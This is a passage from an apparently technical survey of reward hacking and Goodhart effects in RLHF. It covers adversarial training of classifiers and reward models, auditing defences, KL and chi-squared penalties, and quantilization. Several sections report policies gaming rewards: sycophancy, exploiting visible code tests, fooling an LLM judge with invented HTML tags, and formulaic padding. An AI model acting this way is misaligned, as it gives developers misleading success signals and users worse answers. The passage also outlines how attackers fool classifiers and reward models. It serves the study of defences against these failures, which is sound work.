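- Annotators can sample evenly from all of a model's errors. Real annotators find the errors that occur to them, and a language model accepts any text as input.
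- Builders reach the same ε in every round, however hard the data becomes. In practice, developers can also lower ε with a larger model or more computation, which may matter more than the design of the loop.

Shirali and colleagues argue that such generous assumptions make their negative results stronger, since a loop that stalls with ideal annotators is unlikely to do better with ordinary ones. They are less sure that their positive results translate into practical advice. For language models, the forgetting argument seems the most useful, because it gives developers a reason to keep testing for old failures after fixing new ones.

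### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training lowers a model's average loss, so a disastrous failure on one input in a million has almost no effect. Adversarial training aims at the worst input instead. If θ stands for the model's parameters, X for the set of possible inputs and L for the loss, the objective is

min over θ of [ max over x in X of L(θ, x) ].

The adversary solves the inner maximization by searching X for the input with the highest loss, and training then adjusts the parameters to reduce that loss, which is the outer minimization. Much research on image classifiers restricts X to images that differ only slightly from real ones. That restriction is often too narrow for safety, because a problem could come from any input.

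Nobody can search every possible text. Developers train on the worst inputs they have found, and the true worst case may be much worse.

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tested the approach on a deliberately simple task. One language model read three sentences of a story and proposed a fourth. A second model, the classifier, had to reject any continuation that introduced a physical injury to a character. The researchers were interested in settings where a single failure could be catastrophic, and an injury that got past the classifier stood in for such a failure.

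The classifier first trained on labelled excerpts of fan fiction. It then went through three kinds of attack, with retraining after each:

1. Contractors wrote injurious passages that the classifier scored as safe. This gave 1,492 training examples.
2. GPT-3, an earlier language model, paraphrased the contractors' successful passages. The researchers kept the 12,514 training examples that still fooled the classifier.
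3. Contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted the words affecting the score most and suggested replacements that would lower it. This gave 4,904 more.

Each classifier trained on 166,210 passages, with adversarial examples replacing some ordinary ones, so the difference between classifiers can't come from the amount of data.

| Average time to find a failure | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
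|---|---|---|
| With the rewriting tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

The final classifier was harder to fool, but a contractor with the tool could still find about 18 failures in an eight-hour day. The remaining failures tended to be milder. One passage that fooled the original classifier implied that a character had lost a hand, while one of the worst in a small sample from the final classifier only hinted that a character's father was dead. But members of the research team used the same tool to find failures with direct injuries, partly because they searched differently from the contractors. The time it takes to find a failure depends on who is looking, so it is only a proxy for safety.

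All versions of the classifier performed about equally well on an ordinary test. Each missed only two or three of the 2,447 injurious passages in a fresh set of 100,033. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of this reliability to a very strict cutoff, which also rejected about a quarter of harmless passages. The strictness did little harm here because the story model could propose another sentence, and people judged the filtered stories about as good as the unfiltered ones. It would be a bigger problem for a system that has only one acceptable answer to give.

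The experiment showed no sign of the forgetting in Shirali and colleagues' theorem. The final classifier resisted attacks that had worked on earlier versions. Most passages that fooled it would also have fooled those versions, which suggests that retraining didn't create its weaknesses. But three rounds may be too few for forgetting to appear.

### Attacking reward models

Ziegler and colleagues tried to train a language model to do the contractors' job, but failed. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, Adv-RM, that succeeded against a different target, reward models. It uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker to write bad answers that receive high rewards.

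The attacker needs some way to recognize a bad answer without asking a person, and Adv-RM uses a second reward model for this. If R₁ is the score from the reward model under attack and R₂ the score from the other one, the attacker's reward is

R₁ − λR₂,

provided that R₁ is above a threshold, the average score of the starting model's answers to the same prompt. The scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the researchers tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for λ. With λ = 10, an answer that gets 1 from the target and −2 from the other model earns 1 + 20 = 21. An answer that gets 1 from both earns −9.

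The threshold keeps the attacker from gaming its own reward. Without it, an answer that both models score at −3 would earn −3 + 30 = 27, although it reveals no flaw in the target. In an experiment with a gold reward model as judge, the full method succeeded about 93% of the time on training prompts, while a version without the threshold never succeeded.

Bukharin and colleagues attacked three leading reward models and asked people to compare each adversarial answer with an ordinary one. The judges agreed that the higher-scoring answer was worse in 100% of cases for Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model, 83% for a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model and 79% for a 340-billion-parameter one. Skywork's model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, the smaller Nemotron model to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the largest model to answers without punctuation. Most of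 these flaws did not carry over to the other models.

The repair needs no extra human labels. For each prompt, the researchers pair an adversarial answer with a good ordinary answer and mark the ordinary one as preferred. They add about 1,000 such pairs to the training data and retrain the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack stopped working. In RLHF with real preference data, policies trained on the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on a conventional one. Most of the benefit was this added stability, since the best performance in the gold-model experiment was only slightly higher.

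As in the injury experiment, the two models scored almost the same on a standard test. The repaired model scored 84.0% on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, and the conventional one scored 83.3%. Someone choosing between them by these scores would have little reason to expect such a difference in training.

Adv-RM depends on the two reward models having different flaws. If both overrate lists, as every model in Eisenstein and colleagues' ensemble did, the attacker gets no reward for writing lists, so the flaw remains. Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs lowered performance, perhaps because the pairs were too similar. The procedure also took about three times as much computation as ordinary RLHF.

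The experiment also gives a reason not to penalize disagreement within an ensemble equally on all answers. Disagreement between two reward models had almost no correlation with quality among ordinary answers (−0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 among the attacker's answers. Disagreement is therefore a good sign of low quality when answers are unfamiliar to the models, and mostly noise otherwise.

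### Auditing the reward during training

A repaired reward model stays fixed while the policy trains against it, so the policy can still find flaws that the attacker missed. Two methods from 2026 add a check that can respond during training.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains two models against each other. The Hacker is a language model that earns reward for answers that the reward model scores highly and the Auditor does not flag. The Auditor is a small network that uses the reward model's internal activations to estimate the probability that a high-scoring answer is genuinely good. It trains on answers that people preferred and on suspicious answers from the Hacker. An answer counts as suspicious if it scores above the preferred answer and the reward model's activations for it differ in an unusual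 way from those for the rejected answer.

The Auditor then stays fixed during normal RLHF, where the policy receives

R × A^γ

in place of the reward R, and γ sets how severe the check is. On average, the Auditor gave genuine answers a probability of 0.89 and exploits 0.21. With γ = 2, an answer at the first value keeps about 79% of its reward and one at the second keeps about 4%. The reward model's own scores for the two groups were nearly identical.

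Beigi and colleagues compared several defenses. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and gaming means exploiting visible software tests without solving the problem.

| Training | Sycophancy | Gaming of code tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 34.1% | 3.8% |
| RLHF with no defense | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| Reward model repaired with Adv-RM | 47.6% | 36.4% |
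| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 32.3% |
| Auditor checks every answer | 36.4% | 18.4% |

The last two rows both use the Hacker's discoveries, so the gap between them is evidence that checking each answer helps beyond retraining alone. The policy also remained almost as helpful as it was with no defense (78.6 versus 79.2), but it still gamed the tests nearly five times as often as it did before RLHF.

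To keep the Auditor from forgetting old exploits as it learns new ones, Beigi and colleagues store past answers that it still fails to catch and mix them into its training. An Auditor trained on sycophancy detected padding fairly well, and one trained on padding detected sycophancy fairly well, but neither was much better than chance at detecting gamed tests. A developer would therefore need training examples of quite different exploits. Since the policy's reward now depends on A, the policy can raise its reward by fooling the Auditor as well as by improving its answers. Beigi and colleagues expect the Auditor to withstand this because it was trained against a Hacker that was itself trained to evade it.

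*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas et al., 2026) uses the policy's own answers to find exploits during training. Every five training steps, a separate language model reads 32 of the policy's recent answers and their rewards, looks for repeated habits that the reward model seems to encourage, and can write one new penalty. Another model checks every answer against the current list of penalties, and each match lowers the answer's reward by 0.5. A penalty is removed when no answer in the current batch triggers it.

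They tried this method, Dynalize, on clinical counselling and creative writing. With the reward model alone, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and almost every story came to contain the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A single "Okay" is harmless, so a person checking one reply at a time might never object to it. The penalty writer reads answers in batches because the problem is visible only across many of them.

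With the reward model alone, the score on MindEval, a test of mental-health conversations, peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by the end of training. With Dynalize, it peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. In creative writing, the final benchmark score was 60.5 with Dynalize and 54.8 without it. In both tasks, the reward model's score was lower with Dynalize, even though training was supposed to raise that score.

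The counselling result warrants some caution because the model that wrote the penalties also graded the conversations. The advantage was similar with another grader, Kimi K3, which gave final scores of 4.06 and 3.54. One of MindEval's five scales also marks down formulaic replies, which are close to what the penalties target, and the gain was largest on that scale. But scores on the other four scales also improved, by an average of about 0.3 points.

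Baldo and colleagues also tried the more permanent repair, retraining the counselling reward model on about 15,000 new preference pairs made from the behaviours that Dynalize had found. Its test accuracy hardly changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. The policy hacked the new reward model as well, mostly in different ways. This is consistent with the results of Bukharin and colleagues, whose repair also delayed the decline without ending it. When an attack stops working, that particular weakness may be gone while others remain, and finding those takes a different search.

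Dynalize can penalize a habit only after the habit has appeared in the policy's answers. In general, developers cannot rely on adversarial training to remove behavior that their search never triggers.

### What the loop can repair

The word "adversary" covers two roles here. In adversarial Goodhart, the adversary exploits the proxy for its own benefit. A Dynabench worker or Adv-RM's attacker also exploits the proxy, but the designer sees the result and uses it to make repairs. This helps against a hostile agent only if the designer finds the same weakness first.

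An adversary meant to help improve a model can still follow a bad incentive. Dynabench ranked workers on leaderboards, and a confusing sentence may fool a model as easily as one that reveals a real weakness. Ziegler and colleagues' contractors tended to submit borderline cases, especially against the stronger classifiers. Fooling the model is a proxy for finding something important, so the search needs its own checks, such as Dynabench's second reader or Adv-RM's threshold.

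The loop also depends on someone recognizing a failure. The injury experiment worked because most people can tell whether a character gets hurt. But the judges who approved of the robotic hand thought it was grasping the ball, so they would not have reported a failure. Adversarial training therefore does little about construct invalidity. When the work is too difficult for people to judge alone, they need other help, such as debate between models.

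The case for adversarial training is stronger against causal Goodhart. If a reward model has learned to reward length instead of information, an attacker can produce padded answers for a judge to reject. Training on these examples can teach the reward model to stop rewarding length alone. This works only for false cues that the attacker finds and the judge notices.

Searching for adversarial cases helps mostly against extremal Goodhart, because it extends the range of cases in which someone has checked the proxy. Testing Manheim and Garrabrant's wind gauge above its design limit and recalibrating it would make it useful over a wider range, though not at every speed. Adding answers without punctuation to a reward model's training data similarly extends the range of answers for which its scores are useful. Enough optimization pressure can still push a policy beyond the cases the search covered,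 so developers usually also limit how far training can move it from its starting point.

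## Penalizing distance from a base model: KL regularization

A reward model usually learns from answers the language model gave before reinforcement learning began. Its scores are most reliable for similar answers, so developers who use RLHF often limit how far the policy moves from its starting point, the base policy. They subtract a penalty from the reward that is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies.

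KL divergence compares the probabilities that two policies give to each possible output x. For a policy π and a base policy π₀, it is

KL(π, π₀) = Σ π(x) log(π(x) / π₀(x)).

The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. It is zero if the policies are identical and infinite if π ever produces an output that π₀ never would. Suppose the base policy answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question half the time, and training raises this to 90%. The divergence is then 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats.

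Training maximizes

E[U] − β KL(π, π₀),

where U is the reward model's score and β sets the weight of the penalty. The policy that does this best has a simple form, which *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, uses to explain reward hacking:

π*(x) ∝ π₀(x) × exp(U(x)/β).

The formula multiplies each output's probability under the base model by a factor that grows with its score. With β = 0.5, each additional point multiplies an output's probability relative to other outputs by e², or about 7.4. An answer that started out a million times less likely than another must score about seven points higher to become equally likely. A small scoring error on a strange answer therefore does little damage.

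### How the gold score rises and falls

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold reward model that replaced human judges had 6 billion parameters, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. Gao and colleagues optimized against the proxies by best-of-n sampling and by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score as the policy moved away from its starting point. For best-of-n, the divergence follows directly from n:

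KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This formula gives a KL divergence of 1.8 nats for n = 16, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. In reinforcement learning, the divergence has to be measured during the run.

With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fit the change in gold score:

- best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. Differentiating gives a peak at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. If a were 1 and b were 0.2, best-of-n would peak at d = 2.5, which is 6.25 nats or n ≈ 1,400, and its gain would fall to zero at d = 5, or 25 nats. In general, the gain falls to zero at four times the peak's KL divergence for best-of-n and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

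Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. That is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they had already seen. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at zero, so it can't be right for very small distances from the base model.

Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the decline began later. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization, but its score peaked at almost the same divergence.

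Reinforcement learning required far more KL than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. A limit of 10 nats therefore allows different amounts of optimization depending on the method, so KL is a poor measure for comparing optimization pressure across methods.

The two constants correspond roughly to different Goodhart failures. The proxy score rises approximately in proportion to d. If regressional Goodhart were the only problem, the gold score would also rise in a straight line, but less steeply. Gao and colleagues attribute the gap between a and the proxy's slope to regressional Goodhart, and b, which bends the curve down, mostly to extremal Goodhart. Causal Goodhart would look much like regressional Goodhart in these plots, so they can't distinguish the two.

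This reading also suggests that developers would reduce the extremal loss, but not the regressional loss, by collecting fresh comparisons and training a new reward model several times during a run, much like renewing a benchmark. If a and b stay the same each round and the distances add up, k rounds raise the final gold score by b × d × log k. This gain comes entirely from the b term. Gao and colleagues derived this result from their formula and did not test it.

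### Whether the penalty does more than early stopping

Almost all of those runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the policy settled closer to its starting point, but its gold score at any given divergence was no better. Stopping an unpenalized run sooner would have given the same gold score. The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

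The penalty did better in later experiments. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes to follow instructions. Against reference answers, the largest model won 44.2% of comparisons when trained without the penalty and 52.8% with it, and both smaller models also improved. Every run used early stopping, so the gains must have come from some other effect of the penalty. The choice of algorithm may partly explain why these results differ from those of Gao and colleagues, who used PPO, which already limits how far each update can move from a recent version of the policy. Ackermann and colleagues used a simpler method without that limit.

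The effect of a KL penalty also depends on which policy it measures distance from. In a technique called Reference Resets, developers periodically replace the base policy in the penalty with the current policy, which lets the policy move further from the original in stages. Ackermann and colleagues tried this on a summarization task, using a gold reward model to evaluate the results. The win rate of a 1-billion-parameter model rose from 62.2% to 78.1%, and none of the fixed penalty weights they tried matched it. Two of the other three models also improved.

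They attribute the gain to the end of each stage, when training settles into flatter regions where small changes to the policy barely affect the reward. The reward model was also more accurate in those regions. If they are right, distance from the original model only roughly indicates where the reward is reliable.

### Why the size of rare errors matters

KL regularization is easiest to justify when large errors are extremely rare. In the earlier example, the goal V and the error X are independent and normally distributed, each with variance 1. The best policy under the penalty raises the average score by 2/β and the average goal value by 1/β, at a divergence of 1/β² nats. Halving β from 1 to 0.5 therefore doubles the gain in goal value from 1 to 2 and quadruples the divergence from 1 nat to 4. Weakening the penalty always increases the average goal value, although half of the gain in score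 is always error.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a more general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the goal and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and the goal has no upper limit, the goal value grows without bound as β approaches zero. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t, and light-tailed otherwise.

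The guarantee fails when the error is heavy-tailed. For any target reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target while staying within the limit. As the limit shrinks toward zero, the policy's goal value approaches a level no higher than the base policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

The reason is that KL charges little for making a very rare output somewhat less rare. Suppose the base policy produces a certain output once in a million attempts, and training raises this to 1%. The divergence is

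0.01 × log(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 × log(0.99/0.999999) ≈ 0.08 nats,

less than a quarter of the cost of moving "yes" from 50% to 90%. If the reward model overrates that output by 1,000 points, the average reward rises by 10, and the other 99% of answers are no better than before.

When reward errors have heavy tails, there is always a rarer and larger error that a policy can exploit with even less KL divergence from the base model. The proof raises the combined probability of all outputs that score above t to c/t, which increases the average reward by about c or more. The table shows the KL divergence this requires for c = 10 with two kinds of tail.

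| Outputs scoring above | Probability after training | Cost if P(score > t) = 1/t³ (heavy tail) | Cost if P(score > t) = e^(−t) (light tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

The theorem proves that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that reward and divergence would more likely grow together with a fixed β. Reinforcement learning also has to sample an output before it can reinforce it, and a run of a few million samples will probably never produce a one-in-a-billion answer.

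They are more worried about runs that adjust β to hold the divergence at a target. Once the average reward is high, such a run can gain more by making rare exploits more extreme than by improving ordinary answers. They support this argument with a toy model but no experiment.

Keeping only the outputs that score above a cutoff, instead of penalizing KL, has the same problem. If the error in the score is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently heavy tail, the average goal value of the kept outputs falls back to the base policy's average as the cutoff rises. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) estimates that when the error has a thick tail and the measure has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, selecting more strictly than roughly the top half may already be counterproductive. Under the same kind of error, selecting the top 1% safely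 would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

### Tests on real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined how two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling, scored random strings of tokens. They also examined Starling's scores for 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores on random strings and Starling's scores on the Llama texts looked approximately normally distributed. Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous, but a real policy writes text much more like Llama's.

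Since sampling rarely reaches the far end of a distribution, they also searched for strings with unusually high rewards. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and was extremely unlikely under the Llama model. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would raise the average reward by about 0.02 points, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the base model. With the same KL divergence, best-of-n could pick the best of about 1.7 million ordinary answers. There was therefore no sign of catastrophic Goodhart in these reward models, although the search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings.

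If reward models are light-tailed, the theory predicts steady improvement, but Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because error and goal are not independent. The answers with the largest errors may be worse than average because the features that the reward model overrates also make the answer worse.

They give an example in which dependence alone stalls progress. The goal is normal with variance 1, and the score is exact except for middling answers, those with a goal value between −1 and 1, whose error is normal with a standard deviation of 2. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every goal value. But an answer that scores above 6 is almost certainly a middling one with a large error, and no cutoff can raise the expected goal value above 1. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe a worse case, in which the worst answers have the thickest error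 tails, so optimization can make the expected goal value fall without limit.

Optimization may also create heavy tails in reward scores that were not visible beforehand. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), an attack on a reward model produced heavy-tailed scores under KL regularization, and the gold score rose and then fell while the target reward kept rising. Scores on a base policy's ordinary answers are weak evidence about the scores a policy will get after it has learned to exploit the reward model.

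### Charging more for rare outputs

One repair is to replace KL with a divergence that penalizes rare outputs more heavily. The chi-squared divergence is

χ²(π, π₀) = Σ π(x)² / π₀(x) − 1.

| Change in an output's probability | KL | χ² |
|---|---|---|
| From 10% to 20% | 0.044 | 0.11 |
| From one in a million to 1% | 0.082 | 100 |

The second change adds about twice as much KL divergence as the first, but about 900 times as much chi-squared divergence. A standard inequality also limits the gain in average reward to σ × √χ², where σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the base policy. So if σ is finite, a policy can't earn an enormous average reward while its chi-squared divergence stays near zero, even when the reward has heavy tails.

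Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn this into a guarantee about the goal. They assume that proxy and true reward have a correlation r over the base policy's behavior, and count it as reward hacking if optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward below the base policy's. With both gains in units of their standard deviations under the base policy, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

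Suppose the proxy gain is 1.5 and χ² is 4. If r is 0.8, the true gain is at least (1.5 − 1.2)/0.8, or about 0.38. If r is 0.5, the subtracted term rises to about 1.73, which exceeds the proxy gain, so the formula doesn't guarantee any improvement. The penalty must therefore be stronger when the correlation is weaker. Developers don't know r, but they could estimate it by having people judge a sample of the base policy's outputs.

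In RLHF, the chi-squared penalty had only a small benefit over the KL penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues used a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The base policy scored 16.37, and unregularized training lowered this to 9.16. Training with the KL penalty scored 16.81 and training with the chi-squared penalty scored 16.94, a difference smaller than the variation between KL runs. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) also proposes a chi-squared penalty, for training directly on preference data, and supports it mainly with theory. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds* uses the related Rényi divergence, with which the gold score usually rose and then leveled off instead of collapsing.

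### Agents that act over many steps

The case for a different penalty is stronger when small changes accumulate. Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies to give insulin to simulated patients with diabetes. The true reward measures the patient's health, while the proxy prioritizes reducing the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the base policy's choices, but the patient's glucose can drift far outside the healthy range.

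Their alternative penalizes changes in the occupancy measure, which is how often a policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. In the insulin simulator, the base policy scored −72.6 (in thousands, where higher is better) and an unregularized policy scored −599. A KL penalty on individual actions gave −73.4, much better than the unregularized policy but no better than the base policy. A chi-squared penalty on occupancy gave −47.6, close to the −43.4 of a policy trained on the true reward.

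Occupancy penalties also beat action penalties in traffic and pandemic simulators and in a small grid world. These results are for the best of several penalty weights, which a developer couldn't identify without access to the true reward. However, occupancy penalties worked well over a wider range of weights, which makes a good weight easier to find. They are harder to implement, though, because another neural network has to estimate the divergence.

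The two penalties are equivalent when a language model writes a single answer to a single prompt, but they differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same framework.

### Limiting the reward itself

Developers can also cap the reward. If no error can add more than 5 points to an answer's score, an exploit that appears in 1% of answers adds at most 0.05 points to the average. Kwa and colleagues note that bounded rewards prevent catastrophic Goodhart.

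The cap has to apply to the reward for each answer. If developers cap the average reward instead, a policy near the cap gains almost nothing from more reward, and it scores best by moving back toward the base policy while keeping a few extreme exploits. A cap can also misrepresent the goal. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so a trading agent with capped rewards would be penalized no more for ruin than for a large loss.

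*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead adjusts the reward model so that it does not overrate unfamiliar answers. Policies trained with an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one, but those trained with the pessimistic model did not need the penalty.

### Reasoning models often train without the penalty

To teach models to reason, developers usually train them on problems whose answers a program can check. Many use GRPO, which samples several answers to the same question and rewards each according to how it compares with the others. GRPO originally included a KL penalty, but Ackermann and colleagues report that recent work of this kind has generally removed it, citing GLM-4.5 and Olmo. They name Kimi as an exception because its developers kept the penalty for stability.

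Other papers also differ on whether to use a KL penalty. *BFS-PO* (2026) notes that DAPO, a variant of GRPO, has none. *Learning When to Think* (August 2026) sets the penalty's weight to zero, while *iGRPO* (February 2026) keeps the penalty.

Developers drop the penalty mainly because its original purpose matters less when a program checks the answers. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) points out that in RLHF the reward model learned from data that a particular policy generated, so it can become less accurate as the policy changes. A program that compares a final answer with the correct one doesn't have this problem. *Learning When to Think* adds that the penalty hinders exploration by discouraging strategies that the base model rarely uses. Dropping it also saves memory, because developers don't have to keep the base policy loaded during training.

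Ackermann and colleagues compared the two situations by training small Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, with either a program or another language model checking correctness. The table gives the share of test problems that the trained models solved.

| Checker and model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program, 0.5 billion parameters | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
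| Program, 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Language model, 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language model, 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

When the program checked the answers, the KL penalty held the smaller model back and made almost no difference to the larger one. When a language model was the judge, training with the penalty produced a useful model, while training without it ruined the larger model, which had solved 37.5% of the problems before training. The judge could see the correct answer, but the policy trained without the penalty learned to confuse the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. Whether to drop the penalty should therefore depend on how easily the policy can fool the checker, as well as on whether the task is a reasoning task.

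The penalty also helps models keep abilities that the reward doesn't test. *APO* (2025), which trained a model on images and text, found that reasoning improved faster without the penalty but later began to decline, while the penalized model kept more of its general ability. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), the penalty hardly affected accuracy on reasoning tests, where ordinary GRPO averaged 53.4% with it and 54.0% without it.

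Some developers instead use a KL term to keep each update reliable. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) penalizes distance from the recent policy that generated the current batch of answers. Without this term, GRPO collapsed in tests that trained small models from scratch with sparse rewards. Even with such a term, the policy can still move any distance from its starting point over a long run.

### Constraining the updates

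Two methods from 2026 constrain how the model's parameters change instead of how far its outputs move. Gradient regularization, the last column in the table above, penalizes large gradients, which steers training toward the flatter regions found with Reference Resets. It had the best accuracy in all four rows. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model could also be wrong in some flat regions, and the method might lead the policy into them.

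In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) restrict the direction of updates. They first train the model briefly on examples with no loophole to exploit and record the main directions in which its parameters move. During reinforcement learning, they discard the part of each update that lies outside those directions.

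They tested this on mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and a weak KL penalty (β = 0.001) learned to exploit the loophole within about 50 steps. Its true reward peaked at 0.505, then fell to 0.19 after one pass through the data and to zero after two. With gradient regularization, the true reward was 0.39 after one pass but also fell to zero after two. When updates could follow only the single most important clean direction, the true reward was still 0.514 after two passes.

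This is a preliminary result for one 3-billion-parameter model. Deng and colleagues' method also requires clean training data that shows the intended behavior, and performance may suffer on tasks that require something the clean examples don't teach. Allowing more directions gave the model more freedom but weakened the protection. Their experiment still suggests that gradient regularization's success on GSM8K may not carry over to loopholes that are easier to find.

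### Which failures the penalty reduces

The penalty is a reasonable defense against extremal Goodhart when the reward is accurate near the base policy and large errors are rare enough that reaching them would incur a large penalty. It must also be strong enough to keep the policy in that region, and the right strength depends on the reward model. For example, Coste and colleagues' single reward models needed a much stronger penalty than their ensembles.

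Regressional error remains however strong the penalty is. In the normal example, half of the gain in score is error whether β is large or small, so a stronger penalty reduces the real gain and the error by the same proportion. Only a more accurate proxy improves the ratio of real gain to error.

The penalty does little against exploits that the base policy already uses. Suppose the base policy gives a flattering answer and an honest one with equal probability, and the reward model wrongly scores flattery one point higher. With β = 0.1, the best policy under the penalty makes flattery e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as honesty. If the base policy had made flattery a million times less likely than honesty, the same error would leave it about 45 times less likely.

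List-making, which every member of Eisenstein and colleagues' ensemble rewarded, is a more realistic case. If a base policy writes lists 8% of the time, raising this to 50% can add as little as 0.6 nats of KL divergence, about the same as best-of-four sampling. *GuirlVG* (2025), a paper on models that locate items on a screen, tries to correct for this by increasing β for answers with higher rewards, but this makes every high reward harder to pursue, including deserved ones.

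Some cases of causal Goodhart have the same form. If people's answers are often long, padding is already likely under the base policy, so the penalty barely discourages it. The penalty also doesn't help with construct invalidity, because staying close to the base policy doesn't make the reward measure the right thing.

Because KL is an average over outputs, a low value also doesn't rule out rare, serious failures. Raising a harmful output's probability from one in a trillion to one in 10,000 adds less than 0.002 nats to the KL, but a widely used model would then produce that output many times a day. Quantilizers, which choose at random from the best fraction of a base distribution, limit how many times more likely any single output can become, which would prevent such a jump.

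## Quantilization: choosing at random among good options

An AI system whose only task is to make money on the stock market might cause a crash if that paid well enough. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses this example to introduce quantilizers, which its researcher Jessica Taylor proposed. A quantilizer picks an option that scores well on the proxy, but not necessarily the one that scores best. It works in four steps:

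1. Start from a base distribution of options that people trust, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them.
2. Rank the options by the proxy.
3. Keep the top-ranked options that together make up a fraction q of the base distribution.
4. Pick one of these at random, with the same relative probabilities as in the base distribution.

With q = 1, a quantilizer imitates the base distribution. As q shrinks toward zero, it approaches a maximizer that takes the highest-scoring option the base distribution contains. *Embedded Agency* compares quantilization to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. The pick is very likely safe, while a search for the most extreme apple might find the rotten one. This is why Garrabrant recommended quantilization for extremal Goodhart.

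### The limit on harm

Write γ(a) for the probability of option a under the base distribution and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. Options below the cutoff have Q(a) = 0. Options above it have Q(a) = γ(a)/q, and an option that straddles the cutoff gets less. So for every option,

Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

Let c(a) be the harm that option a would do, which is zero or more. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all options gives

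Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) c(a).

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, or 10 times for q = 10% and 100 times for q = 1%. This limit holds whichever Goodhart mechanism is involved, even if the worst options get the highest proxy scores. Designers don't need to know which options are harmful.

Taylor also proved that quantilizers get the highest expected proxy score of any method with this protection. Since the designer doesn't know where the harm lies, the limit has to hold even if all of it comes from a single option, so no option can become more than 1/q times as likely. The expected score is highest when the top-scoring option gets as much probability as this rule allows, then the next one, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which is how a quantilizer assigns them.

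### A proxy that is right on average

The same argument describes cautious optimization with an unreliable proxy. Suppose the size of the proxy's error averages at most k over the base distribution, but nobody knows which options have the large errors. Treating the error as the harm, its average size among the quantilizer's choices is at most k/q. If U is the proxy and V the goal, then

E[V] ≥ E[U] − k/q.

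The table applies this formula to a proxy whose scores under the base distribution are normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average size of the error is 0.05.

| q | Average proxy score | Largest possible average error | Guaranteed goal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
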